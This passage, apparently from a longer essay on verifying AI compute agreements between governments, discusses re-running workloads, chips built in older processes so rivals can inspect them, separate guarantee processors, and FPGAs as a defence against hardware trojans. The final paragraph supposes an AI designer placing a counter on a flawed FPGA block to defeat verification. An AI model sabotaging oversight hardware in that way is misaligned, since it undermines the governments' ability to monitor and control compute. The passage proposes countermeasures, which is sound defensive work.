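A better candidate is rerunning a sample of an AI workload to confirm what the operator claims, as in the MIRI design. Such workloads consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, with many of the multiplications done in parallel. But they normally use floating-point numbers, and translating these into this arithmetic takes a lot of computation, so the two governments might have to agree on a whole-number version of the workload.

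The method guarantees only that results are correct. The fast chip could still leak any data it receives or stop responding, so it has to be isolated and should never hold the signing key.

### Chips that people can inspect

A small core that holds the key and the counter could be made entirely in an older process, with an openly published layout and no lookalike cells. Rival laboratories could then image samples and compare them with the same published layout. The core would be slower and use more power. In Zebra's figures, one multiplication of 61-bit numbers takes 26 nanoseconds at 350 nm and 2.3 at 45 nm. The older circuit is 39 times as large and uses about 1,000 times as much energy.

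That is acceptable for signing reports. At 10 million clock cycles a second, Parfait's verified chip would take several seconds per signature. But it rules out measuring an accelerator's traffic. Suppose the traffic is 400 gigabytes a second and the chip multiplies every eight bytes once. At 350 nm this would take 1,300 multipliers, which would cover about 3,500 square millimetres, several times the size of the largest accelerators, and draw 11 kilowatts. A process such as 90 or 65 nm would be a less extreme choice, and Puschner and colleagues found every change they had made at those sizes.

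Using an older process also means putting the guarantee processor on a separate chip from the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne note that the processor would be harder to bypass if they shared a chip, because an attacker would have to alter signals that never leave it. But the processor would then have features as tiny as the accelerator's, which microscopes could hardly check. A separate chip is easier to inspect but also easier to disconnect, so security depends more on the tamper-proof enclosure around both chips.

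Larger features may eventually let inspectors check chips without destroying them. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang developed a way to see the silicon inside a packaged chip, but according to *Researchers Spot Silicon-Level Hardware Trojans in Chips*, it does not show enough detail to check individual cells. The method could still reveal a chip with the wrong size or overall arrangement, and inspectors could use it on every chip instead of a sample.

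Some designers of open security hardware prefer an FPGA. Kumari (2014), in *nasty attack vector to consider*, a message to one such project, argues that the manufacturer can't predict which block will do which job, so it doesn't know where to put a trojan. An AI designer that knew of a flaw in a particular FPGA could still arrange its circuit so that the counter landed on the flawed block. The governments could guard against this by randomizing the placement for each chip after the designer hands over the netlist, then comparing the result with the netlist again.
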